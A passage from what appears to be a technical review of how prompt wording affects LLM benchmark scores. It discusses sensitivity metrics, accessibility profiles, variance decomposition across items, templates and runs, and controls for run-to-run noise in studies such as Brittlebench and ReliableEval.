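The PromptSensiScore, or PSS, is the average of S over all items. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, it is the probability that two different, randomly drawn wordings of an item lead to different results. In the five-question example, items 2 and 3 each have two answers of one kind and three of the other, so 6 of the 10 pairs of answers to each item differ and S is 0.6. The other items have an S of 0, because a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. The PSS is therefore 1.2/5 = 0.24.

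With 12 wordings, S is 0.17 if the model fails on one, 0.41 if it fails on three, and 0.55 if it fails on half. Since 0.55 is the maximum, a PSS of 0.3 is higher than it may look. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as robust if its PSS is below 0.1.

On Arena Hard, a set of demanding requests, the five models' PSS ranged from 0.249 to 0.266. Replacing Llama-3 8B with Llama-3 70B changed response quality by 0.275 on average, so rewording a request affected its score nearly as much as switching to a model almost nine times the size. On AlpacaEval, the PSS was only 0.013 to 0.036.

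That low figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Cao and colleagues, whose requests also came from AlpacaEval. They report standard deviations of 12 to 19 points on a 100-point scale between wordings of the same request, which implies that two wordings typically differ by roughly ten points or more. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zhuo and colleagues also used a version of AlpacaEval that corrects scores for response length with a statistical model, and this correction may have reduced differences between individual responses.

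### Accessibility profiles

In the October study, Faghih and colleagues define an item's accessibility, A, as the probability that a model correctly answers a randomly chosen wording of the item. They estimate A by the share of tested wordings that the model gets right (aᵢ in the example). An item is reliable for a model if A is 1, absent if A is 0 and brittle if A is in between. The accessibility profile is the set of A values for all items in a benchmark.

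The profile can be used to predict what happens when a model meets k wordings of an item. The average chance of at least one success, and the average chance that every attempt succeeds, are

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ,

Reliable@k = average of Aᵏ.

An item with an accessibility of 0.6 has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts (Access@5) but only an 8 per cent chance of five successes (Reliable@5). Access@k is relevant to a programmer who can test each answer and try again, and Reliable@k to a company whose software acts on every answer without a check. When answers are scored right or wrong, the PSS equals Access@2 minus Reliable@2, which is the probability that exactly one of two different wordings succeeds.

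The next table gives the median across the tested models for each benchmark, in per cent. Each column has its own median, so the brittle share does not exactly equal the any-correct share minus the reliable share.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Reliable | Any-correct | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
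| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |

The brittle share is low on SimpleQA because most of these models can't answer the questions in any wording. It is highest on TruthfulQA, where the median model gets about half of the questions right. A model's brittle share therefore means very little unless it is reported with the benchmark and the model's accuracy.

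Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how many requests they handle and how dependably they handle them. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much weaker Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal average accuracy across the wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini handled fewer of the requests (6.8 points behind on Access@5) but handled them more dependably (9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5).

Faghih and colleagues looked for such reversals among 118 pairs of models whose averages differed by at most 2 points. In 62 pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Some reversals between models with nearly equal averages are a matter of arithmetic. For k = 2, for example, the two measures always add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, a lead on one measure means a deficit on the other. Only 11 pairs had reversals with differences of more than 2 points on both measures,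 and in 8 of these both differences were statistically significant.

The profiles also suggest that reasoning does not always make a model more consistent. In their first study, the researchers found that six sizes of Qwen-3 were, on average, more accurate and more consistent with reasoning turned on. In the second, reasoning raised the reliable share on four benchmarks, for example from 70.5 to 78.3 per cent on GSM8K. But on MMLU it lowered the reliable share by 10.9 points, while accuracy fell by only 3.0. Lunardi and colleagues also found that consistency on their multiple-choice exams fell by about 7 per cent when models reasoned step by step. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that a chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to diverge when the wording changes, and that this outweighs the benefit of reasoning on questions that need little calculation.

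Profiles need not take much more work than an ordinary test. Faghih and colleagues tried using two wordings for each of half the items, which requires as many answers as one run of the full benchmark. On every benchmark except the small MATH-500, they could estimate a model's average over all wordings to within 5 points about as dependably as its ordinary accuracy on the same items. Two wordings are also enough to estimate Access@2 and Reliable@2 on the larger benchmarks, but not to establish that an item is reliable over ten wordings.

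### Everyday requests and their worst wordings

Cao and colleagues, who compared the highest and lowest scores for each request, found the largest differences. Each score is the estimated percentage chance that a model's response beats a reference response from GPT-4 Turbo, so 50 means the two are equally good.

| Model | Original | Worst | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 19.96 |
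| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 19.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 23.97 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 31.04 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 29.18 |

Llama-2-70B-chat would have slightly outperformed the reference model with the best wording of every request, and lost to it more than nine times out of ten with the worst. No user would see either score across many requests, because nobody consistently picks the best or the worst wording. The average of 29.18 is closer to what users ordinarily experience. The worst score is still useful as a warning about single requests. The gap between the best and worst scores isn't a fixed property of the model, because it grows with the number of rewrites.

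Cao and colleagues found almost no wordings that were bad for every model, which benchmark designers could have removed and users could have learned to avoid. The three Llama-2 models had the same worst wording for 2 per cent of requests, the two Gemma models for 13 per cent, and all seven models for practically none. This is a strict test, since two unrelated models would have the same worst wording out of eleven for only 9 per cent of requests.

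Cao and colleagues' comparison of full rankings is more informative. For each request, they ranked the wordings by each model's score and calculated Kendall's W, the measure of agreement used earlier for rankings of models. The average across all seven models was 0.238. Unrelated rankings would give about 0.14, or one divided by the number of models, so the models' rankings agreed only slightly. Cao and colleagues also report higher values within model families, 0.443 for Llama and 0.548 for Gemma. Most of that difference comes from the smaller number of models, because the chance values are 0.33 for the three Llama models and 0.50 for the two Gemma models.

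They then tried to predict the bad wordings for one model at a time, in four ways:

- They checked whether models do better on text that they find more predictable. The correlation was positive for about as many requests as it was negative.
- They used a test for text that the model may have seen in training, which looks at the least predictable words of the prompt. It showed only a weak relationship that was not statistically significant.
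- They trained a small network to pick the better of two wordings from the model's internal activity. It was right about half of the time, as a coin toss would be.
- They asked the models themselves which wording would lead to a better response. Llama-2-70B-chat did best, but chose correctly in only 59 per cent of cases even when the choice was between the best and the worst wording.

A developer can avoid the problem by combining wordings. Cao and colleagues averaged a model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings to produce a single response. With this method, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31.36, slightly above its usual average. The worst score rose to the same figure, but only because all the wordings now shared one response. The method takes several times as much computation, and it didn't help every model. Llama-2-13B-chat fell to 17.26, almost 7 points below its usual average.

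### Why the two worst-case scores can't be compared

The 9.38 for Llama-2-70B-chat and its 45-point range are not directly comparable with the results of template tests. A per-item worst score can be far below a worst-template score even when the answers are identical, as in the four-item grid earlier. With only two items and two wordings, the two scores can differ by 50 points. Polo and colleagues found a gap of around 10 points between the best and worst template within a typical MMLU subject, but the larger range for reworded items doesn't mean that rewording items matters more than four times as much.

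| | Wording A | Wording B | Worst result for the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Item 2 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If A and B are templates, each has an accuracy of 50 per cent, so the worst template scores 50 per cent. If they are separate rewrites of each item, the researcher takes the worst result for each item first, and the score is 0 per cent. The model has given the same four answers in both cases. With yᵢⱼ as 1 if the answer to item i under wording j is right and 0 otherwise, the general rule is

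average over i of (minimum over j of yᵢⱼ) ≤ minimum over j of (average over i of yᵢⱼ).

The per-item worst score equals the worst-template score only if one template is the worst, or tied for worst, on every item. Otherwise the per-item score is lower, because it uses the worst wording for each item. The same applies in reverse to the best scores, so the range from worst to best is also wider when researchers calculate it per item.

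Anyone with the individual answers from a template test can also calculate the per-item score, which is the one to use when comparing the test with a study of rewritten items. A fair comparison also needs the same items, number of wordings and scoring. The ProSA study tests templates and rewritten requests on different benchmarks with different scoring, so it can't show which kind of rewording matters more.

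### Consistent models can be consistently wrong

A model can give the same answer to every wording without understanding any of them. Lunardi and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more consistent among larger models (0.79).

The researchers suggest that small models may repeat an answer because they barely process the meaning of the question, but they don't explain why the most consistent small models are also wrong most often. In their results, four of the weakest models, from three developers, have the same accuracy as one another to two decimal places on each of the six exams, always close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most likely, each of them picks the same option number for every question. Such a model is perfectly consistent, and a few of them would be enough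 to lower the correlation for small models.

Refusals can have the same effect. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B declined to answer 96 per cent of the SimpleQA questions. It had conflicting labels on only 4 per cent of the questions, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-4.1. However, it answered only 1 per cent correctly, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4.1. Low scores on open requests also have little room to vary. This may be why Cao and colleagues found that scores varied somewhat more between wordings for the larger Llama-2 models than for the smallest, even though the larger models scored higher on average.

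All-correct accuracy gives a model no credit for repeating a wrong answer. It doesn't replace a measure of consistency, because a low value can mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it answers erratically. Reporting the reliable, brittle and absent shares separately distinguishes these cases.

### Finding the unstable items

Rewording every item also shows which individual results to distrust. In the October study by Faghih and colleagues, the median model passed the original wording but failed most wordings, or the reverse, on 15 per cent of TruthfulQA items and 11 per cent of MMLU items. Of the GSM8K questions it failed in the original wording, the median model could answer 64 per cent under some other wording and 28 per cent under most wordings. A researcher who studies a model's errors to find out what it can't do would therefore be misled by many of them.

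Unstable items seem to be easier to predict than bad wordings. Zhuo and colleagues compared sensitivity (S) on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with the probability that a model gave to its chosen answer. For InternLM2-20B-Chat, this probability averaged 0.88 on items with an S below 0.15 and 0.53 on items with an S above 0.45. The drop was smaller for InternLM2-7B-Chat, from 0.41 to 0.24, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 0.85 to 0.78. The study varied the templates, so the result may not fully apply to reworded questions. If it does, a researcher with a limited budget could run each item once and reword only those where the model gave its chosen answer the lowest probability.

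## Why can the average hold steady while single answers change?

Rewording every question in a large benchmark can change hundreds of answers but barely move the overall score, because about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Rewording the template also changes answers, but more of the changes go in the same direction. Researchers can use a simple statistical model to explain this difference and calculate how many wordings a test needs.

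### The parts of a score

Let y be 1 if a model answers item i correctly under wording j in run r, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

y = μ + αᵢ + τⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼᵣ,

where μ is the average over all items and wordings, and the other parts are departures from it.

| Symbol | Part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | Item effect | A question about a famous event is easier than most |
| τⱼ | Shared wording effect | A clearer instruction raises scores on all items |
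| γᵢⱼ | Item-by-wording effect | One phrase misleads the model on one question |
| εᵢⱼᵣ | Run-to-run noise | The model answers differently when the same prompt runs again |

Each kind of departure averages to zero over all the items, wordings or runs that could have occurred. Its variance (Var(τ), for example) is the average of its squared values, so larger departures give a larger variance.

### What averaging removes

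Suppose a researcher runs V templates on N items, R times each. A template's shared effect is the same on every item, so averaging over items leaves it intact, and only averaging over templates reduces it. The item-by-wording effects differ in all N × V cells of the grid and cancel much faster. Together with the noise, they give the average score a variance of

Var(τ)/V + Var(γ)/(N × V) + Var(ε)/(N × V × R).

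Now suppose that every item has V rewrites of its own. No wording appears on more than one item, so each rewrite has its own τ as well as its own γ, and the test can't separate them. If the rewrites are independent of each other, both parts shrink with the total number of rewrites:

(Var(τ) + Var(γ))/(N × V) + Var(ε)/(N × V × R).

Suppose Var(τ) is 0.0004, so that a typical template raises or lowers the whole score by about 2 points, and Var(γ) is 0.05. Suppose also that there is no run-to-run noise and that the items are fixed. The researcher then wants the score on exactly these questions, so the item effects add no uncertainty. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is then the typical distance between the measured score and the average over all possible wordings.

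| Test | Answers needed | Variance from wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one template | 1,000 | 0.0004 + 0.05/1,000 = 0.00045 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 items, one rewrite each | 1,000 | 0.0504/1,000 = 0.00005 | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 items, nine templates | 9,000 | 0.00045/9 = 0.00005 | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 items, one template | 10,000 | 0.0004 + 0.05/10,000 = 0.000405 | 2.0 points |
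| 10,000 items, one rewrite each | 10,000 | 0.0504/10,000 = 0.000005 | 0.2 points |

One set of independent rewrites is as precise as nine templates and needs a ninth of the answers. Using ten times as many items hardly makes the template test more precise, because it does not reduce the variance of 0.0004 that comes from the choice of template.

Single answers are equally unstable in both tests. When answers are either right or wrong, the probability that two random wordings of an item give different results is twice the variance within the item, here 2 × 0.0504, or about 10 per cent. Switching templates therefore changes about 100 of the 1,000 answers, as does switching from one full set of rewrites to another. With rewrites, typically 55 answers change in one direction and 45 in the other, which moves the score by 1 point. With templates, the split is more like 65 to 35, which moves the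 score by 3 points.

Faghih and colleagues found this pattern with reworded questions. A steady average over rewritten items is weak evidence that the model is reliable on any one of them, because averaging can hide a lot of instability.

### When rewrites do not cancel

The calculation for rewrites assumes that they are independent, and a single paraphraser can break this assumption. A model that writes all the rewrites may make every question longer, more formal or more explicit. If this habit helps or hurts the tested model, it does so on every item, and neither more items nor more rewrites from the same source will average it out. With h as the effect of the habit, the variance from wording becomes

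Var(h) + (Var(τ) + Var(γ))/(N × V).

If Var(h) is also 0.0004, the standard error for one rewrite per item rises from 0.7 to 2.1 points, and the advantage over a single template is gone. Using several paraphrasers with different habits would reduce this error, because Var(h) is then divided by the number of paraphrasers. With four, each rewording a quarter of the items, the standard error is about 1.2 points.

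A researcher can look for such a habit by comparing average scores on two sets of rewrites from different sources. In the example, independent rewrites would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points, so a larger gap suggests that at least one paraphraser has a habit that affects scores. When Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 on three kinds of paraphrase, all written by GPT-4o, its accuracy was about 5 points lower on each. That drop is far too large to come from independent effects over thousands of questions.

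The original wording can also have an advantage on all items at once, for instance because the model saw the questions in training. Most of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested did better on the original MMLU questions than on a typical mix of wordings. This suggests an effect shared across items, but the cause could be the original wording or how GPT-4o mini reworded the questions.

That study also used the same template for all the reworded questions, so any effect the template had is present in every score. The standard error of 0.7 points in the example applies only if each rewrite replaces the whole prompt, as in Cao and colleagues' everyday requests. If the researcher rewords only the question and keeps one template, the scores may cluster tightly around a value that another template would have shifted by 2 points.

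### Are the questions fixed or a sample?

The item effects drop out of the example because the researcher cares only about those 1,000 questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models that also cover the case where the researcher wants to generalize to similar questions. Their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, was published as AI 800-3 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the larger population of similar questions.

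For generalized accuracy, the variance has an additional term, Var(α)/N. If the model in the example answers 75 per cent of questions correctly, the total variance of single answers is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Wording accounts for 0.0504 of this, which leaves 0.137 for Var(α), the variance between items. The standard error is then 2.4 points with one template and 1.4 with one rewrite per item. Rewriting each item still gives a smaller error, but the advantage shrinks because rewording doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

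The NIST model splits the variance into variance between questions and variance within questions, which reflects inconsistent results on the same question. Models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two BIG-bench Hard tasks, but their results on each question were more consistent for word problems about tables than for judging whether an argument is logically valid.

NIST's announcement does not name wording as a separate component of variance, and where its effects appear depends on how the evaluator runs the test. If the repeated trials all use the same prompt, the within-question variance contains only run-to-run noise. Wording effects specific to each item then look like differences in difficulty between questions, and the effect shared by all items is hidden in the overall average. A question can thus appear hard because of one confusing phrase, however often the evaluator repeats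 it. If each trial uses a new wording, all the effects of wording move into the within-question variance, mixed with the noise. NIST recommends more trials per item to estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, but repeating an unchanged prompt can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt.

### How large is the shared effect in practice?

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) provides real values for the shared effect. It treats the form of a benchmark's prompts as a random draw. For multiple-choice tests, a draw can change the wording of the instruction, the order of the options, their labels and the separators between them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the same 5,700 MMLU questions in every draw.

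On MMLU, the variance of the score between draws was below 0.00005 for two of the models (a standard deviation of less than about 0.7 points) and 0.0031 for the least stable one (5.6 points). The worked example's variance of 0.0004 lies between them.

Changes that are independent from question to question can't explain the highest value, 0.0031. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is never more than 0.25, so independent changes in 5,700 answers add at most 0.25/5,700, or about 0.00004, to the variance of the score. Nearly all of the 0.0031 must come from something that changed many answers together. The phrasing may not have been the cause, since the draws also changed the layout and the order of the options.

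GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has only 198 items, and the same limit is 0.0013. Four of the five models had variances of 0.0010 or less there, which item-specific changes and run-to-run noise alone could produce. A small benchmark can therefore show a wide spread between templates even if no template is better than another.

Lior and colleagues also give a method for choosing the number of draws. A researcher runs a cheap reference model on 100 draws, then finds the smallest number of draws that has at least a 90 per cent chance of giving a mean and variance within 0.01 of those from all 100. If the budget can't cover that many draws, the researcher can accept a larger margin of error.

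By the usual normal approximation, getting the mean within 1 point takes about three draws for a model with a variance of 0.0001 between draws, and about 84 for a model with a variance of 0.0031. Basing the number of draws on a reference model is therefore risky. On MMLU, the least stable model's variance was more than ten times that of any other model, so a number based on any of the others would have been far too low for it. The researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit for Llama-3.3-70B, but the two models are from the same family.

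They leave open how the size of the benchmark affects the number of draws needed. The variance formula suggests that adding items reduces the number needed to average out item-by-wording effects and noise, but not the number needed to average out the shared effect.

### Brittlebench's item and prompt components

Brittlebench, the test by Romanou and colleagues, measures instability in single answers instead of in the average. It has fifteen kinds of alteration in four groups:

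- changes to words and spacing, such as typing errors, deleted short words and split words
- quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases that change the vocabulary, change the syntax or reword freely

The main comparison covers six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answers each version of an item once. With Aᵢ as the share of versions of item i that a model answers correctly, the total variance of its answers has two components:

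item component = variance of Aᵢ across items,

prompt component = average of Aᵢ × (1 − Aᵢ).

The brittleness score is the prompt component divided by the sum of the item and prompt components. In the four-item grid used earlier to explain crossed and nested designs, each item has three versions, and the model answers 3, 2, 1 and 2 of them correctly. The item component is 0.056 and the prompt component is 0.167, so the brittleness score is 75 per cent. Both halves of the grid have the same score because the calculation uses only the number of correct answers in each row, not which template produced them.

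Romanou and colleagues found a score of roughly one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Across models, the prompt component accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Differences between items were the largest source of variance on the other four benchmarks.

A score of one half means that the prompt component makes up half of the total variance, not that half of the benchmark result is in doubt. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy, the total variance is 0.16, so the prompt component would be 0.08. Two randomly drawn versions of an item would then give different results 16 per cent of the time.

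The researchers suggest that MMLU and GPQA have high scores because many models have reached a similar level on them, so robustness now separates the models. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. A model that can't answer a very hard question may pick a different option after each alteration, and the prompt component will rise even if the model understood every version equally well. The component also includes run-to-run noise because each version gets only one answer, so Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the effect of the alterations. They also note that a harsher set of alterations would automatically raise the score.

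### Are Brittlebench's alterations nested?

Brittlebench applies the same fifteen kinds of alteration to every item, so its design is only partly nested. However, the statistical model in Romanou and colleagues' appendix has only one term for the item and one for the alteration of that item. It has no term for an effect that a kind of alteration has on all items.

The average scores confirm that this matters. If rewording affected each item independently, the effects would nearly cancel over thousands of questions, and all fifteen averages would be close together. These are some of the results for Qwen-3 8B, averaged over the six benchmarks.

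| Alteration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.5 |
| Quotation marks before and after | 62.0 |
| Typing errors | 70.0 |
| Short words deleted | 72.6 |
| Spaces before and after | 78.5 |
| Vocabulary changed | 78.3 |
| Syntax changed | 77.9 |
| Free rewording | 78.1 |

Across all fifteen alterations, the standard deviation of these averages is 4.4 points, a variance of about 0.002. If the alterations account for half of this model's variance, as they do for most open models, the prompt component is about 0.09. The shared effects are only about 2 per cent of that, so the missing term hardly affects the brittleness score.

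The effect on predictions about the average is much larger. Taken literally, the nested model predicts that a random alteration would move the average over 1,000 items by about 1 point. Including the shared effects raises that to about 4.5 points. The shared effects can therefore account for nearly all of the instability in the score, even though they account for only one fiftieth of the instability in single answers.

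The three kinds of paraphrase come much closer to a true nested design. This model's averages on them have a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points. All three could still share a pattern typical of GPT-4o, which comparing the three kinds would not reveal.

### Total evaluation error

Messing's total evaluation error framework extends the same kind of statistical model to other choices in an evaluation, such as the temperature setting (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) and the model that grades the answers, and to interactions between these factors. A researcher first runs a pilot that tests every item with several prompt versions, repeating the runs, and estimates the size of each error component. The researcher then projects how the error would change with more items, prompts, graders or runs.

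The main problem this framework identifies is that ordinary confidence intervals usually reflect only the variation between items. They get narrower as the benchmark grows, but the shared wording effect stays the same, so a larger benchmark can make a researcher more confident in a score that depends on one arbitrary template. In the worked example with one template, a 95 per cent interval of this kind would contain the true generalized accuracy only 73 per cent of the time with 1,000 items, and 32 per cent with 10,000. Messing found the same decline in simulations.

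### How to spend a fixed budget

With N items, V wordings and R runs of each prompt, a researcher collects B = N × V × R answers. The noise term in the variance formula is Var(ε)/B however B is divided, so repeated runs of the same prompt bring no benefit that new items or wordings wouldn't also bring. Repeated runs are worthwhile only for measuring the noise itself, or when there are no more items or wordings to add.

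Messing compared three ways of using the same budget on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The first used a single prompt and ran every question three times, the second used a single prompt and ran every question once, and the third followed the framework's projections, adding more items first and then, once the pool was used up, more versions of the prompt. The third had roughly half the typical error of the single-prompt strategies, which stopped improving after they had covered all 200 questions. The comparison somewhat favors the framework, because the full MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and a single-prompt test would take far longer to run out of them.

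Messing found that item differences made up 43.4 per cent of the variance on MMLU and prompt wording only 0.5 per cent. But with 200 items and one prompt, averaging divides the variance specific to an item or a run by 200 and doesn't reduce the variance from wording. If item- and run-specific variance makes up the other 99.5 per cent, it also falls to about 0.5, so wording contributes about half of the error variance in the average.

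The best use of the money depends on the task. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that 43.9 per cent of the variance came from graders disagreeing about particular items, and less than 5 per cent from the wording of their instructions. Using three graders and three prompt versions cut the standard error by 49 per cent and cost nine times as much as a single setup. The complete design cost 120 times as much and reduced the standard error by only a further 3 per cent.

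According to Messing, a pilot of 30 items, two prompts and three runs (180 answers) is enough to identify the largest component. But it is too small to measure the shared wording effect, because two templates give only one difference to estimate it from. By chance, that estimate could easily be close to zero or more than three times the true value.

A researcher can also reduce the shared effect without collecting more answers. With ten templates and 1,000 items, they can randomly split the items into ten groups of 100 and use a different template for each group. In the worked example, this reduces the standard error from wording from 2.1 to about 0.9 points, which is close to the result for separate rewrites, without rewording any questions. But the model answers each item only once, so the test can't show which answers depend on the wording.

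### More than half of the variance, or half of one per cent?

Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt. That figure and the 0.5 per cent are both shares of the variance in single answers, but they cover different effects, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Romanou and colleagues | Messing |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-wording effects | Included in the prompt component | Separate component |
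| Changes to the prompt | Fifteen kinds, including typing errors and padding | Five versions of the instruction |
| Run-to-run noise | Included in the prompt component | Separate component |
| Share due to the prompt | More than half | 0.5 per cent |

In the model Messing uses, the prompt component is only the shared effect. Brittlebench's prompt component includes everything that can change the answer to an item, and the shared effect is a small part of it. By the estimate above for Qwen-3 8B, shared effects made up about 2 per cent of the prompt component, which was about half of the variance, so they accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the total. When only the shared effect is compared, the two studies have similar results.

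Other differences add to the gap. Typing errors and rows of quotation marks do more damage than a reworded instruction, and the two studies tested different models. The available results don't show how much each contributes.

The 0.5 per cent may also be too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the instructions and its versions may be more alike than those of human researchers. Messing therefore treats his estimates for the prompt as a lower bound. With only five versions, chance could easily make the estimate a third of the true value, or nearly twice that value.

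## How much of the measured instability comes from wording, and how much from chance and scoring?

Run-to-run noise alone can make an item look sensitive to wording. Suppose a model answers an item correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. If a researcher tries ten wordings once each, the model gets all ten right only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). In the other 65 per cent of cases it gets at least one wrong, and a reader would probably blame the wording. Mistakes by the scoring program can have the same effect.

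### Extreme scores depend on the number of tries

The model's average accuracy on this item is 90 per cent however many wordings the researcher tries, but the gap between its best and worst scores tends to grow with each added wording. Cao and colleagues measured this growth for Llama-2-70B-chat. They took every possible subset of the eleven wordings of each request and averaged the gap between the best and worst scores. The last column of the table gives the gap expected if the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, scaled to match the measured gap at two wordings.

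| Wordings | Chance that all are right, at 90% each | Measured gap, best to worst (points) | Gap expected from random draws (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 81% | 16.33 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 73% | 24.49 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 59% | 33.60 | 33.7 |
| 8 | 43% | 40.99 | 41.2 |
| 11 | 31% | 45.48 | 45.9 |

The 45-point gap depends heavily on the choice of eleven wordings. The eleventh wording still added 1.3 points, and the bell curve predicts a gap of about 54 points with twenty. The gap can't grow forever, since scores can only range from 0 to 100, but these increases count against Cao and colleagues' argument that the scores level off and that ten rewrites are therefore enough.

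Chance could explain the close match between the last two columns, but so could real differences between wordings if they followed a bell curve. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how much the score varies when the request stays the same, and Cao and colleagues report no reruns or error bars. Their description of the test also gives no temperature setting.

If half of the variance in these scores were noise, either from the model or from GPT-4 Turbo's grading, eleven runs of a single wording would produce an average gap of about 32 points (45.48/√2). Removing the noise from the test of eleven wordings would also leave a gap of about 32 points, because only the variances add up. Subtracting the noise gap from the measured gap of 45.48 points would leave only 13 points and greatly understate the effect of wording.

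### Running the same wording again

A control for chance is to run the original wording as many times as there are rewrites and calculate the same score for both sets of answers. If a model gets 59 per cent of items right under all five rewrites, and 60 per cent right in all five runs of the original, rewording has made little difference. The number of runs must equal the number of rewrites for any score that depends on the best or worst result.

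Disagreement between pairs of answers is easier to work with, because two runs of each wording are enough. Let p and q be a model's chances of answering an item correctly under two wordings. Then

disagreement between wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

disagreement between runs of one wording = 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q).

Subtracting the average of the two rerun figures from the disagreement between wordings leaves exactly (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, answers to different wordings disagree 42 per cent of the time. Reruns disagree 18 per cent of the time under the first wording and 48 per cent under the second, an average of 33 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent is 0.3², the square of the real difference between the wordings.

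Rerunning only the original can therefore mislead. A reader would attribute 24 points of disagreement to rewording if the original is the steadier of these two wordings, and rewording would appear to make the model more consistent if the original is the less steady. It is safer to rerun at least some of the rewrites as well.

This control need not take much computation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, advises researchers to estimate noise from repeated answers to each question rather than from the overall scores of several runs. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

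### What studies with reruns have found

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to answer in JSON, giving the category and some words copied from the text. The researchers ran each template, the original and three rewordings, three times at a temperature of 0.2.

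The choice of category was fairly stable. Six of the eight models chose the same category under the original and a reworded template 90 to 96 per cent of the time. In three runs of the original template, these models chose the same category every time for 94 to 98 per cent of items. Agreement was higher across the repeated runs even though three answers had to match instead of two, so rewording probably had an effect, but only of a few percentage points.

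Some rewordings had a far larger effect on the format. The table gives the percentage of items for which the scoring program found valid JSON in all three runs of the original prompt, or in the responses to both prompts in a pair.

| Model | Original, all three runs | Original and rewording 1 | Original and rewording 2 | Original and rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
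| Granite-3.3-8B | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.4 | 31.1 | 97.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.8 | 14.6 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 34.7 | 18.0 | 34.8 | 4.0 |

Chance can't explain a fall from 98 to 31 per cent, but the rewordings may not be fully equivalent. The original template and rewording 2 both say that the copied phrases must form a list. Qwen failed on rewordings 1 and 3, which ask for three phrases without using the word "list". In the paper's example of a failure, Qwen named the right category but wrote the phrases one after another without the brackets that mark a list. This explanation doesn't fit Llama-3, which did well with rewording 3 and badly with rewording 2.

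The paper also reports compliance with all the format rules, but consistent failure counts as stability in its rerun figures. Olmo-3 was 94.5 per cent stable by this measure, although only about 12 per cent of its responses to the original template followed the rules.

Chance plays a larger part when a request has many acceptable answers. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, to recommend products. They measured the overlap between two lists of recommended brands as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists from two runs of the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. For simple rewordings, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (software for managing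 customer relationships), the average overlap was 0.29.

More than half of the missing overlap also occurs with identical prompts, so without the reruns the researchers might have attributed all of it to wording. The remaining difference is still large, but it is only a rough estimate of wording's effect, because the reruns used a separate set of 50 prompts and some of the "simple" rewordings change the request a little. For example, asking a model to compare the top products could reasonably lead to a longer list than asking which one to buy.

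The share due to chance also depends on what the researcher scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between runs of the same prompt made up about 11 per cent of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas, but 34 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas.

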